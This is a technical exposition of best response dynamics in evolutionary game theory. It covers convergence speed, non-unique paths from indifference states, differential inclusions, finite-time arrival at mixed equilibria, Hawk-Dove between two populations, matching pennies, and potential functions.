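Imitation can be slower still when people interact mainly with their neighbours. Hwang, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet (2010), in *Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games*, simulated a coordination game on a two-dimensional surface. The payoff for matching was 2/3 on one strategy and 1/3 on the other, and the better strategy's starting share varied across the surface around the mixed equilibrium of 1/3. Under imitation, areas with different strategies formed and could persist, and the move to the better equilibrium was extremely slow. When players chose best replies with small random perturbations, the population converged everywhere exponentially fast. Some of the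 slowness under imitation comes from the small payoffs, which are a third of those in diag(1, 2), so the simulation's 22 units of time correspond to only about 7 in that game.

### Predicting how fast a convention takes over

Under the best response dynamic, we can forecast play in diag(1, 2) from just the current share playing D and the rate at which people revise. Suppose 40% of firms use technical standard D, and each firm reconsiders its choice every two years on average. One unit of time is then two years, so 90% of firms will use D after 2 × ln 6 ≈ 3.6 years, and 99% after 8.2 years.

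An unknown revision rate can be estimated from early data. Suppose the share using D rises from 40% to 52% in the first month. The share using the other standard has fallen to 0.48/0.60 = 80% of its starting value, so the revision rate is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 per month, and D will reach 99% about 18 months after the start. The same extrapolation would fail under imitation, because a population that has barely changed for a long time may be about to change quickly.

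The benefit of a larger campaign to promote D also depends on the dynamic. Under the best response dynamic, D reaches 99% after 4.2 units of time if the campaign raises its share just past the threshold, to 0.34, and after 3.9 if it raises the share to 0.50. Under the replicator dynamic, the times are 7.9 and 3.3, so the larger campaign cuts the wait by more than half.

Adoption data may help identify the mechanism at work. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, compares the adoption curves that different mechanisms produce. If people merely delay before adopting, the share of adopters is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the adoption rate. This curve is steepest at the start, so it is never S-shaped. The best response path above 1/3 has the same form but starts at d(0) instead of zero. But under the replicator dynamic, a path that starts just above 1/3 is S-shaped and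 accelerates until about 74% of the population plays D.

Contagion, in which people adopt after contact with an adopter or hearing about the innovation from outside, can also produce an S-shaped curve. Young proves that adoption by contagion cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted, however much people differ in their rates. Under the replicator dynamic, adoption can still accelerate past that point, because D becomes more rewarding as it spreads and people who meet a D player become more likely to switch.

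If some people revise more often than others, the curve still has no S-shape, but its tail is longer. Young shows that under pure delay the curve flattens over time for any mix of rates, because quick adopters switch first and leave the slow ones behind. For example, suppose half the population revises at rate 0.5 and half at rate 1.5, and 40% of each group starts out playing D. The average rate is still 1 and the initial speed is still 0.6, but D takes 6.8 units of time to reach 99%, instead of 4.1. A forecast based on early data would therefore predict that the last few holdouts switch sooner than they do.

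Differences in payoffs have a larger effect, because they give people different thresholds. Let G(d) be the share of people for whom D is the best reply when a share d plays it. If people revise at rate 1 regardless of their thresholds, the best response dynamic becomes

ḋ = G(d) − d,

which has the same form as Young's equation for threshold models with delay. When everyone has the threshold 1/3, G jumps from 0 to 1 there, and we are back with the original game. If thresholds are instead spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5, the jump disappears. The tipping point is then 2/7 ≈ 0.286, and the velocity near it is only 7/3 times the distance from it. From 0.30, D gains about 3 percentage points per unit of time at first, accelerates until half the population plays it, and then approaches 100% exponentially. So an S-shaped adoption curve does not rule out best replies, and the abrupt departure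 from the threshold in diag(1, 2) depends on everyone having the same payoffs.

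## Indifference states: many paths from one starting point

The formulas for the coordination game diag(1, 2) cover every starting point except d = 1/3. At this indifference state, U and D are equally good, so the velocity can be anything from −1/3 to 2/3, depending on what fraction of the revising players choose D. The starting point therefore does not determine the path.

### All the solutions from d = 1/3

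Although the range of velocities is wide, there are only a few kinds of solution:

- The population stays at 1/3 for ever.
- It stays until some time T and then moves towards everyone playing U, with d(t) = (1/3)e^(−(t−T)).
- It stays until some time T and then moves towards everyone playing D, with 1 − d(t) = (2/3)e^(−(t−T)).

The delay T can have any length, and T = 0 means that the population leaves at once.

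The list is complete because a path that leaves 1/3 never returns. Below 1/3, U is the only best reply, so ḋ = −d and d can only fall, which means it cannot climb back. Similarly, a path above 1/3 can only rise. Any time a path spends at 1/3 therefore comes in one unbroken stretch at the start, and the earlier formulas determine everything after that.

The argument also shows that most of the allowed velocities have no effect. If half of the revising players chose D at 1/3, the velocity would be 1/6, but d would immediately exceed 1/3 and from then on every revising player would choose D. Only a velocity of zero can last at 1/3. It requires one third of the revising players to choose D at almost every moment of the wait, though no player has a reason to help maintain this proportion.

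At time t, the share of the population playing D can be anywhere from (1/3)e^(−t) to 1 − (2/3)e^(−t), depending on when the population left 1/3 and in which direction. At t = 1 this range runs from 0.12 to 0.75, and at t = 3 from 0.02 to 0.97. Each state in the range other than 1/3 corresponds to exactly one delay. For example, if half the population plays D at t = 1, it must have left 1/3 at t = 0.71. The width of the range is 1 − e^(−t), which is the share of players who have had a chance to revise.

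Oyama (2014), in *Lecture Notes on Set-Valued Dynamical Systems*, studies such sets of reachable states in general and shows that a small change in the starting point cannot make distant new states reachable. But the set can shrink suddenly. At t = 1, a population that started at d = 0.334 can only be at 0.755, and one that started at d = 0.333 can only be at 0.123. Only a population that started at exactly 1/3 can reach the states in between.

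A tie-breaking rule does not settle which path the population takes. Suppose that indifferent players toss a coin, so that half of them choose D and the velocity at 1/3 is 1/6. The population then cannot stay at 1/3, but it can still leave at once in either direction, even towards U. A solution only has to satisfy the equation at almost every moment, and a path that leaves at once spends a single instant at 1/3. Tie-breaking can matter more when the number of players is finite.

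### Why a solution exists when uniqueness fails

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem, the usual guarantee of a single solution, does not apply here because the velocity jumps at 1/3. As Sandholm states it, the theorem requires a constant K that limits how much the velocity changes per unit change in the state. Between d = 0.333 and d = 0.334 the velocity rises by 0.999, so K would have to be at least 999. Each time we choose states ten times closer together on either side of 1/3, K would have to be about ten times larger, so no constant is large enough.

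The existence of a solution requires much less. Oyama considers differential inclusions of the form ẋ ∈ G(x) − x, where G(x) is a set of population states, and proves that at least one solution starts from every state if G has three properties. The best reply map BR has all of them:

- **Nonempty values.** BR(x) always has a member, because one of finitely many strategies must earn the most.
- **Convex values.** An average of two members of BR(x) is also in BR(x), because it still uses only best replies.
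- **A closed graph.** If the states xₙ approach x, and members yₙ of BR(xₙ) approach y, then y is in BR(x). This holds because payoffs are continuous, so a strategy that is best at states arbitrarily close to x is also among the best at x.

Without these properties, the anti-coordination game diag(−1, −1) can have no solution starting from d = 1/2. Revising players choose D when d is below 1/2 and U when it is above, so a path cannot leave d = 1/2. If all indifferent players had to make the same choice, the velocity there would be 1/2 or −1/2, so the path could not stay either. Convexity lets the players split between U and D, which makes zero velocity possible. A rule that all indifferent players choose D would also rule out a solution, because it violates the closed graph property: U is the best reply just above 1/2 but would not be allowed at 1/2.

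Researchers sometimes use a differential inclusion even when their model has a definite tie-breaking rule. In *Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026), players arrive one after another and each chooses once, based on what earlier players chose. Indifferent players pick the option that comes first in a fixed order. The corresponding differential equation is discontinuous, so Vyas and colleagues replace it with an inclusion and find that the process can settle exactly at a discontinuity.

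### When a tie leads to several paths

Whether several solutions start from a tie depends on how the population moves on either side of it, since a jump in velocity alone doesn't produce them. In *Games between Two Populations with Selfinteraction under Best Response Dynamics*, Stejskal (2008) distinguishes the possibilities for two populations with two strategies each, whose members play against both their own population and the other.

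If paths approach the boundary between two best response regions from one side and leave it on the other, the population crosses the boundary and changes direction. This happened in the Haruvy and Stahl game in the previous section, when the third strategy overtook the first. If paths approach from both sides, the population has to stay on the boundary, which Stejskal calls a coerced motion. The solution is unique in both cases, but not if paths lead away on both sides, as at d = 1/3. The population can then stay on the boundary, which Stejskal calls a sliding motion, or leave it at any time.

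*Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion for two players with three strategies each. Many ties that seem to offer a choice of paths allow only one solution, because the surrounding motion immediately reverses any departure from it. There are several solutions only if the players can stay on the set of ties and can also leave it in either of two directions.

With three strategies, a population can slide from one indifference state to another. In the coordination game diag(1, 1, 1), each strategy's payoff is its share of the population, so the best reply is whichever strategy is most common. The states where strategies tie for most common form a Y, whose three arms run from the equal split to the midpoints of the triangle's sides.

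Suppose the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the revising players divide equally between the first two strategies, these remain tied while the third dies out, and the population moves along an arm of the Y towards (1/2, 1/2, 0). At any time, it can leave the arm and head towards the first or the second pure state. If all three strategies start with equal shares, the population can go directly to any of the three pure states. It can also stay where it is for a while, move along any arm for a while, and then leave that arm for a pure state. Once it has started to move along an arm, the strategy whose share is shrinking can no longer take over.

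### How often a population reaches such a tie

In potential games, a population is unlikely to start exactly at a tie. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* proves that solutions in these games are unique from almost every starting state, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume.

The exceptions include some states that are not ties themselves. Suppose two separate populations play diag(1, 2) against each other, and 20% of the first and 40% of the second play D. Members of the first population switch to D because more than 1/3 of the second plays it. Members of the second switch to U because less than 1/3 of the first plays D. After ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 units of time, both shares reach 1/3, and the populations can rest at the mixed equilibrium for any length of time before moving to either pure state. This is possible only because both shares reach 1/3 at the same time. If 41% of the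 second population had played D at the start, the first population's share would have passed 1/3 while the second's was still above it, and both populations would have moved to D.

The proof that such cases are exceptional has two steps. The first shows that any path converging to a mixed equilibrium reaches it in finite time. Near the equilibrium, the game's potential function increases along the path at a rate at least proportional to the distance from the equilibrium. The potential differs from its equilibrium value only by an amount proportional to the square of that distance, so the path can close the gap in finite time. The second step shows that the dynamic cannot compress a set of starting states with positive volume into a single point in finite time, so the starting states that lead to the equilibrium have zero volume. The proof applies to games that are regular, a technical condition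 that almost all potential games satisfy.

Zeeman's game, named after the mathematician Christopher Zeeman, is not a potential game, and ties are much harder to avoid there. Its strategies are U, M and D, and the rows of its payoff matrix are (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0). There are three Nash equilibria: everyone plays U, the population divides equally among the strategies, or 4/5 play U and 1/5 play D. From the equal split, the population can rest, or it can go straight to everyone playing U and never return. It can also make a round trip:

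- If four fifths of the revising players choose U and one fifth choose D, these two strategies remain tied as best replies while M's share falls. After 0.69 units of time, the shares of U, M and D are about 0.57, 0.17 and 0.27.
- Suppose that all revising players now choose D. This makes D the only best reply, but M earns 5 against D, so the spread of D soon makes M equally good. The two are tied after another 0.06 units.
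- From then on the motion is coerced. Any excess of D players makes M better and any excess of M players makes D better, so 3/8 of the revising players choose D and 5/8 choose M. U's share falls, and after another 0.47 units the population is back at the equal split.

The whole trip takes 1.22 units of time. Once the population is back, it has the same options as before, so it can repeat the trip forever or leave for U after any number of rounds. Sandholm credits Hofbauer's 1995 paper with discovering that solutions can keep leaving and returning to an equilibrium forever.

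The starting points that lead to this situation fill the triangle whose corners are the equal split, the equilibrium (4/5, 0, 1/5) and the state (1/2, 0, 1/2). This triangle makes up one tenth of all population states by area. From anywhere inside it, the population reaches the equal split in finite time, and the model does not determine what happens next. From any state outside the triangle and not on its edges, the population ends up with everyone playing U.

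### Allowing small errors in what players see

In *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, Gilboa and Matsui deal with this ambiguity by asking where a population can end up instead of which path it takes. Players in their model may misjudge the current state by up to a small distance ε. One state is accessible from another if paths with such errors lead to it, or arbitrarily close to it, as ε shrinks to zero. Getting close is enough because a population approaching a pure state never reaches it.

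The states in a cyclically stable set are accessible from one another, but no state outside the set is accessible from them. A socially stable state is the only member of such a set.

We can apply this test to the coordination game diag(1, 2), where D is the only best reply whenever d is above 1/3. If everyone plays D and players misjudge d by less than 2/3, they keep choosing D. The population therefore cannot leave this pure state, so the state is socially stable. The same reasoning works for any strict equilibrium. Its strategy earns strictly more than the others, and because payoffs are continuous, it remains the only best reply at all states close enough to the equilibrium.

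Suppose players at the mixed equilibrium, d = 1/3, may misjudge d by up to 0.01. Either strategy can then look best between d = 0.323 and d = 0.343. All revising players may choose D until d passes 0.343, after which D is the only possible choice. The same happens with any smaller error, so the pure state in which everyone plays D is accessible from 1/3. By the same argument, so is the other pure state. The mixed equilibrium is therefore not socially stable. It cannot belong to a larger cyclically stable set either, because that set would have to include the pure states, and play cannot return from them to the mixed equilibrium.

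In Zeeman's game, the state in which everyone plays U forms the only cyclically stable set, although some solutions cycle for ever. This state is a strict equilibrium and is accessible from every other state, so any cyclically stable set must include it. No other state is accessible from it, so the set contains nothing else. The cycles do not count as stable because the population can leave them permanently whenever it is at the equal split.

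Small errors also help join paths. If g is accessible from f and k is accessible from g, then k is accessible from f, even if the first path only comes close to g. To prove this, Gilboa and Matsui take the path from g to k and let the revising players make the same choices starting from a state near g. The distance between the two paths never grows, so these choices are still best replies to states close to the true one. Gilboa and Matsui use this property to prove that cyclically stable sets exist, and a similar argument shows that at least one such set is accessible from every starting state.

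A game may have more than one cyclically stable set, however. From d = 1/3 both pure states are accessible, and the definition does not determine which is more likely or how long the population will wait before it leaves. For any fixed ε, the definition also lets a population that starts within ε of 1/3 go either way, and this band of ambiguous starting points disappears only as ε shrinks to zero. Gilboa and Matsui also note that a slight change in payoffs can change the cyclically stable sets abruptly, and that such a set may be a cycle that contains no equilibrium.

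Their paths must also have a definite forward velocity at every moment. Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics report in *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics* (2013) that Hofbauer argued against this restriction and for admitting every path that satisfies the inclusion at almost every moment. In some versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors, the restriction excludes paths that spiral out of the mixed equilibrium, because they turn infinitely often in the first instant and so have no initial direction.

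### Dropping fragile best replies

Balkenborg and colleagues instead reduce the number of best replies that players consider. They start with a game between two populations. The first chooses between T and B, and the second between L and R. Both players earn 1 unless B meets L, in which case both earn 0.

T always earns 1, while B earns q, the share of the second population playing R. R also always earns 1, while L earns p, the share of the first population playing T. When all four strategies are in use, T and R are the only best replies, so the populations move in a straight line towards (T, R). But when everyone in the first population plays T, L earns as much as R. The second population can then move away from R, and if all its revising players choose L, the share playing R falls as e^(−t). The equilibrium (T, R) is therefore not stable on its own under the ordinary best response dynamic,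 even though the populations approach it from every state where all four strategies are in use.

Balkenborg and colleagues consider these drifting paths superfluous, because L is never better than R and is worse whenever anyone plays B. They therefore allow a strategy at state x only if it is the only best reply at states arbitrarily close to x. The refined best response dynamic is the inclusion ẋ ∈ σ(x) − x, where σ(x) contains all mixes of these strategies. L is never the only best reply, so revising players no longer choose it, and (T, R) becomes stable.

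The refinement also removes some strategies that no other strategy dominates. In another of their examples, A earns 2, 1 and 1 against an opponent's three strategies, B earns 2, 2 and 0, and C earns 2, 0 and 2. A always earns the average of B and C, so it can be a best reply only when those two tie. Any difference between the probabilities of the opponent's second and third strategies makes B or C better than A, so the refinement excludes A.

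One justification is that players are cautious and, among equally good options, choose only those that are strictly best in some nearby situations. Another is that players have slightly different beliefs about the current state. If these beliefs are diverse enough, hardly anyone holds the exact belief that makes a strategy like A a best reply.

The two approaches give different answers in the game with T, B, L and R. The cyclically stable set consists of all the equilibria, including the one in which the whole second population plays L, while the refined dynamic selects only (T, R). Allowing errors does not stop the drift, because a player who sees almost everyone playing T may believe that everyone does, which makes L look as good as R. Gilboa and Matsui accept that weakly dominated strategies such as L can survive, because players may not know about payoff differences that arise only against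 strategies nobody uses.

Every solution of the refined dynamic is also a solution of the ordinary one, but several solutions can still start from the same point. In the coordination game diag(1, 2), U is the only best reply when d is just below 1/3, and D is the only best reply when d is just above it. The refinement therefore allows both strategies at d = 1/3 and keeps all the solutions from there, including the delayed ones. It also keeps all the paths from the equal split in Zeeman's game, because each of the three strategies is the only best reply somewhere nearby.

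A stricter refinement of the same kind would not help. Balkenborg and colleagues prove that, if no player has two strategies with identical payoffs, σ is the smallest map that always includes a best reply and has the convexity and closed graph properties needed for existence. Any rule that allows fewer choices at d = 1/3, such as the coin toss, lacks one of these properties. The population's direction from d = 1/3 depends on details the equation leaves out, such as the order in which a finite number of players revise, or small random differences in how they value the two strategies.

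## Anti-coordination: reaching a mixed equilibrium in finite time

In the anti-coordination game diag(−1, −1), players are also indifferent at the mixed equilibrium, d = 1/2. But here the population moves towards it from both sides, reaches it within 0.69 units of time from any starting point, and stays there.

### The arrival time

Players lose 1 when they meet someone using the same strategy, so the rarer strategy is always the best reply. The best response dynamic is therefore

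- ḋ = 1 − d when d < 1/2,
- ḋ ∈ [−1/2, 1/2] when d = 1/2,
- ḋ = −d when d > 1/2.

Below 1/2, the share playing U is 1 − d(t) = (1 − d(0))e^(−t), which falls to 1/2 when e^t = 2(1 − d(0)). Above 1/2, d(t) = d(0)e^(−t) falls to 1/2 when e^t = 2d(0). The arrival time is

- t = ln(2(1 − d(0))) from below,
- t = ln(2d(0)) from above.

From d = 0.1 this gives a time of ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59. In a population of 1,000, 900 people start with U, and everyone who revises chooses D. The population is evenly split once 400 of those 900 have revised. The longest time is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, starting from a pure state, where half the population has to revise.

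As in the coordination game, the population moves toward a pure state that it would never reach, but here the mixed equilibrium lies on the way. The population reaches this equilibrium in finite time because it is still moving at a speed of 1/2 when it arrives, and the few players who wait longest to revise don't delay its arrival.

If the mixed equilibrium is at d = m instead of 1/2, the arrival time is ln((1 − d(0))/(1 − m)) from below and ln(d(0)/m) from above. This time can be long when m is close to 0 or 1. With m = 0.99, a population that starts with everyone playing U takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of time to reach the equilibrium, because 99% of the players have to revise before it gets there.

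### Why the solution is unique

Consider two paths, one at d_a and the other at a lower share d_b, and let s_a and s_b be the shares of revising players who choose D on each. The distance between the paths changes at the rate

(s_a − s_b) − (d_a − d_b).

D is less attractive where more people play it, so s_a is never larger than s_b. The distance between the two paths therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), so paths that start together stay together. In the coordination game s_a can exceed s_b, which allows several paths to leave d = 1/3.

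Paths from different starting points can merge, however. Populations that start at 0.1 and 0.8 are both at 1/2 after 0.59 units of time, and from then on their starting points cannot be determined from the population state.

Under a smooth dynamic, paths cannot merge. K limits how quickly the velocity changes with the state, which is also why smooth dynamics linger near d = 1/3 in the coordination game. Because of this limit, two paths that start a distance δ apart are still at least δe^(−Kt) apart at time t. One of the two can be the path that rests at the equilibrium, so the other can approach the equilibrium but never reach it. Sandholm points out this contrast between the best response dynamic and smooth dynamics.

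The table shows how long a population that starts at d = 0.1 takes to approach the mixed equilibrium at d = 1/2 under three dynamics. The replicator equation for this game is ḋ = d(1 − d)(1 − 2d), and the Smith equation for d < 1/2 is ḋ = (1 − d)(1 − 2d).

| Share playing D | Best response | Smith | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.57 | 3.12 | 8.40 |
| 0.499 | 0.59 | 5.41 | 13.00 |
| 0.4999 | 0.59 | 7.71 | 17.61 |
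| 0.5 | 0.59 | never | never |

In a population of 100, a share of 0.49 is one person short of the equilibrium, so the first row matters more in practice than the last. Larger payoffs would shorten the Smith and replicator times, but these dynamics would still not reach the equilibrium in finite time.

The population can reach the mixed equilibrium in finite time even if its velocity is continuous. Suppose players revise at a rate equal to the square root of the payoff gap, as Zusai's tempered dynamic allows. The velocity then falls continuously to zero at 1/2, and the population arrives there after 1.46 units of time. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so no constant K limits how quickly the velocity changes with the state.

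### What keeps the population at one half

At d = 1/2, the population stays there only if half of the revising players choose D. Suppose that by chance 60% of them choose D. The share playing D rises just above 1/2, which makes U strictly better, so all revising players choose U until the share returns to 1/2. An excess of U players disappears in the same way.

Best replies on either side of the equilibrium therefore move the population back towards it, although players at the equilibrium are indifferent between the strategies. These replies also produce the equilibrium proportions when the split is uneven. In a Hawk-Dove game with two thirds Hawks at equilibrium, the share of Hawks rises at speed 1/3 just below that point and falls at speed 2/3 just above it. A population that hovers around the equilibrium thus spends twice as long below it as above, so on average two thirds of the revising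 players choose Hawk. In a simulation with large time steps, each correction overshoots the equilibrium.

Individuals can keep switching while the shares stay constant. If the choices of revising players at d = 1/2 do not depend on their current strategies, a quarter of the population moves from U to D per unit of time and another quarter moves from D to U. Someone who plays U now will be playing U after t units of time with probability (1 + e^(−t))/2, which is 68% after one unit and 52% after three. In the long run, each person spends half the time on each strategy. In the idealised continuum, indifferent players could instead all keep their current strategies. The shares would be the same, so data on the shares alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

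The same payoffs make the mix evolutionarily stable. Sandholm calls a state evolutionarily stable if, at every other nearby state, a small group of newcomers with the stable state's mix of strategies would earn more on average than the existing population. For example, at d = 0.6, an evenly split group earns −0.50 on average and the existing population earns −0.52. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game diag(1, 2) fails this test because at d = 0.4, a group in which one third play D earns 0.667 on average and the existing population earns 0.680.

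### Hawk-Dove between two populations

The mixed equilibrium of Hawk-Dove attracts the population when players are matched within one population, but not when they are matched across two separate populations. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) compares the two cases using the same payoffs. Two Hawks earn 0 each, two Doves earn 9 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk earns 15 and the Dove 3. If a share h of a player's possible opponents are Hawks, playing Hawk earns 6 − 9h more than playing Dove, so Hawk is the better strategy when h is below 2/3.

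In a single population, this drives the share of Hawks to 2/3 from both sides. Now suppose that members of population 1 meet only members of population 2, and let h₁ and h₂ be the shares of Hawks in each. Population 1 responds to h₂ and population 2 responds to h₁. We can draw the population states as a square, with h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical axis. The lines h₁ = 2/3 and h₂ = 2/3 divide it into four regions:

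- **Lower left, with few Hawks on both sides.** Hawk is the best reply for everyone, and the state moves towards the upper right corner, where all players are Hawks.
- **Upper right, with many Hawks on both sides.** Dove is the best reply for everyone, and the state moves towards the lower left corner, where all are Doves.
- **Lower right, with many Hawks only in population 1.** Population 1 moves towards all Hawks and population 2 towards all Doves. The state never leaves this region.
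- **Upper left, with many Hawks only in population 2.** The roles are reversed, and the state never leaves this region either.

Suppose both populations start with 50% Hawks, so the state is on the diagonal h₁ = h₂. Both shares rise to 2/3 in ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 units of time. The populations can then stay at this mixed equilibrium, or leave at any time toward either corner where one population is all Hawks and the other all Doves.

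If population 2 instead starts with 45% Hawks, both shares rise at first. Population 1 again reaches 2/3 after 0.41 units of time, when population 2 has 63% Hawks. As soon as h₁ passes 2/3, Dove becomes the best reply for population 2, and its share of Hawks starts to fall. Population 1 keeps moving towards Hawk because fewer than 2/3 of its opponents are Hawks. One unit of time later, population 1 has 88% Hawks and population 2 has 23%. After another two units, the shares are 98% and 3%.

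In general, the population that starts with more Hawks ends up with only Hawks. The ratio of the two populations' Dove shares stays constant in the lower left region, and the ratio of their Hawk shares stays constant in the upper right region, so neither population can overtake the other. The diagonal separates the starting points that lead to the two outcomes. It also separates them under the replicator dynamic, as *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) describes for two players who adjust their probabilities of playing Hawk. Oprea and colleagues note that the one-population case is the two-population case restricted to the diagonal, where the mix is stable.

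With two populations, the mixed equilibrium is unstable because extra Hawks in one population make Hawk less attractive only to the other. When the other population turns to Dove, Hawk becomes even more attractive to the first. If we swap the names of the strategies in population 2, the game becomes a coordination game, with everyone playing the strategy of the same name in each pure equilibrium. We can't do this in a single population because we can't rename the strategies for only one side of each encounter.

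A potential function shows the same thing geometrically. The function

f(h₁, h₂) = 6h₁ + 6h₂ − 9h₁h₂

increases whenever either population moves towards its better strategy. Along the diagonal, f is highest at the mix, where it equals 4. Along the line that crosses the diagonal at right angles there, f is lowest at the mix, so the mix is a saddle point. Sandholm proves that in potential games an isolated equilibrium is stable under the best response dynamic, and attracts nearby states, exactly when it is a local maximum of the potential. The result in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* that almost every starting point leads to a pure equilibrium fits this example, since the exceptions lie on the diagonal, which has no area.

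Everyone earns 5 at the mixed equilibrium. At the pure equilibria, the Hawks earn 15 and the Doves 3, so the average rises to 9 but the Doves are worse off. They stay Doves because one who switched to Hawk would earn 0 against the other population's Hawks. Despite this inequality, Oprea and colleagues found that laboratory play moved towards a pure equilibrium with two populations and close to the mixed equilibrium with one.

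*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) points out that multi-population dynamics also describe a single population whose members can see which role they have in an encounter and choose accordingly. If animals can tell who arrived first at a piece of food, for example, "escalate if first, otherwise back down" can become the convention. But the result depends on players knowing the population state. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) shows that two Hawk-Dove populations can settle at the symmetric mix when players see only a small sample of opponents' actions.

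### Matching pennies: approach without arrival

In matching pennies, members of population 1 win 1 if the two coins match and lose 1 otherwise, and population 2's payoffs are the reverse. Let p and q be the shares playing heads in populations 1 and 2. Population 1 prefers heads when q > 1/2, and population 2 prefers heads when p < 1/2. The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2.

The best replies now form a cycle. When both populations mostly play heads, population 2 switches to tails. Population 1 then follows it to tails, population 2 returns to heads, and population 1 follows again. The state circles around the mix, and we need a measure of distance to tell whether it gets closer. The best available payoff is |2q − 1| in population 1 and |2p − 1| in population 2, while the average payoffs of the two populations always add up to 0. The total that players could gain by switching to best replies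 is therefore

G = |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|.

For example, if both p and q are above 1/2, then G = 2(p + q − 1). Population 1 is moving towards heads and population 2 towards tails, so ṗ = 1 − p and q̇ = −q, which gives Ġ = 2(1 − p − q) = −G. The other three regions give the same result, so G(t) = G(0)e^(−t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If the populations start at the mix, G stays at zero, so they cannot leave.

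Suppose that everyone in both populations starts with heads, so that G(0) = 2. The path changes direction whenever one of the shares passes 1/2:

| Turn | Time | p | q | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/4 |

The pattern continues, with turn n at time ln(2n), when G = 1/n. After five units of time, the path has turned 74 times. Near the mix, each share still changes at a speed of about 1/2, but the populations move around the mix in ever smaller loops instead of straight into it.

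We can compare this with the one-population anti-coordination game by calculating the same kind of gain there, as the best payoff minus the average payoff. It satisfies

Ġ = −G − 2ḋ².

The additional term appears because people who switch to the rarer strategy reduce its advantage for everyone else in their population. The speed of d is at least 1/2 until the population reaches its mix, so this term alone reduces G by at least 1/2 per unit of time, and G reaches zero in finite time. In matching pennies, switching doesn't change the advantage of either strategy for others in the same population. Sandholm proves that Ġ ≤ −G in a broad class of games, and the proof gives equality when the game is zero-sum. Standard Rock-Paper-Scissors in a single population is also zero-sum, and the population likewise approaches its mix without reaching it.

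Sandholm's comparison of dynamics shows that the Smith dynamic converges in matching pennies too, while the replicator dynamic circles the mixed equilibrium forever at the same distance. This equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable, because only pure states can be when players never meet members of their own population. A mixed equilibrium can therefore attract populations that use best replies without being evolutionarily stable.

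Berger (1998), in *Best Response Adaptation for Role Games*, considers people who switch between the two roles from time to time and have one action for each. In zero-sum games this population also converges to equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique, people's actions for the two roles become statistically independent. In matching pennies, the people in each role end up split equally among the four combinations of heads and tails. This holds regardless of the relative size of the two groups and how often people switch roles.

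### A rule for two-strategy games

To classify the mixed equilibrium of a two-strategy game, we only need to know how a strategy's advantage changes as more opponents play it. For the payoff matrix A, this slope is

k = A₁₁ + A₂₂ − A₁₂ − A₂₁.

It measures how fast the advantage of strategy 1 over strategy 2 grows with the share of opponents playing strategy 1. With two populations, each has its own payoff matrix and its own slope, k₁ or k₂. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, use these slopes to divide almost all two-population games with two strategies into those equivalent to zero-sum games and those equivalent to games of common interest. If the game has an equilibrium at which both strategies are in use in every population, the rule is:

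| Matching | Slope | Mixed equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population | k < 0 | Attracts, and the population arrives in finite time | diag(−1, −1), with k = −2 |
| One population | k > 0 | Unstable | diag(1, 2), with k = 3 |
| Two populations | k₁ and k₂ have the same sign | Unstable | Hawk-Dove, with k₁ = k₂ = −9 |
| Two populations | k₁ and k₂ have opposite signs | Attracts, but the populations only approach it | Matching pennies, with k₁ = 4 and k₂ = −4 |

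With two populations, it matters only whether the two signs are the same or opposite, because swapping the names of one population's strategies reverses both. Another way to check is to start from any pair of pure strategies and let the two populations take turns choosing best replies. If they cycle through all four pairs, the mixed equilibrium is attracting. Hofbauer and Hopkins report that in almost all such games, small disturbances to players' payoffs may shift the equilibrium slightly but do not change the overall behaviour.

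Many situations lie between one population and two. Suppose that two equally large groups play the Hawk-Dove game above, and that each player has a fraction w of their encounters within their own group. For w > 1/2, the potential function has its maximum at the mix, so the mix attracts both groups. For w < 1/2, the mix is a saddle point, and one group moves toward Hawk and the other toward Dove, though some players in a group may still differ from the rest. At exactly w = 1/2, both groups face the same opponents, so best replies bring the overall share of Hawks to 2/3 but do not determine how the Hawks are divided between the groups.

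## Three or more strategies: tests for convergence and cycling

In a one-population game with two strategies, the sign of the slope k determines whether a mixed equilibrium attracts or repels the population. With three or more strategies, the population may also cycle forever. Two tests rule this out for large classes of games. The easier test is whether the game has a potential function, which rises along every path. A game without one may still be contractive, in which case play converges even if the equilibrium is mixed. A game that fails both tests may converge or cycle, and we have to follow its paths to find out which.

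### Looking for a potential function

A game has a potential function f if f changes at the rate Fᵢ − Fⱼ when players move from strategy j to strategy i. Revising players give up the average payoff and gain the best one, so

ḟ = best payoff − average payoff = G,

where G is the gap from the previous section. It is positive everywhere except at Nash equilibria. A cycle is therefore impossible, because the population would have to return to a state with a lower f.

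Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, considers games in which both players in a match always earn the same, so that the payoff matrix A is symmetric. Half the average payoff is then a potential function, and every path converges to a connected set of equilibria. Hofbauer compares this with Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" in biology, that natural selection raises average fitness. In the coordination game diag(1, 2, 3), for example, the average payoff starts at 0.6 when the initial shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, rises to 1.35 after 0.69 units of time, and approaches 3.

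A matrix need not be symmetric to have a potential. Adding the same number to every entry of a column changes all payoffs equally and leaves the best replies as they were, so it is enough if such additions can make the matrix symmetric. With three strategies, they can do so exactly when

A₁₂ + A₂₃ + A₃₁ = A₂₁ + A₃₂ + A₁₃.

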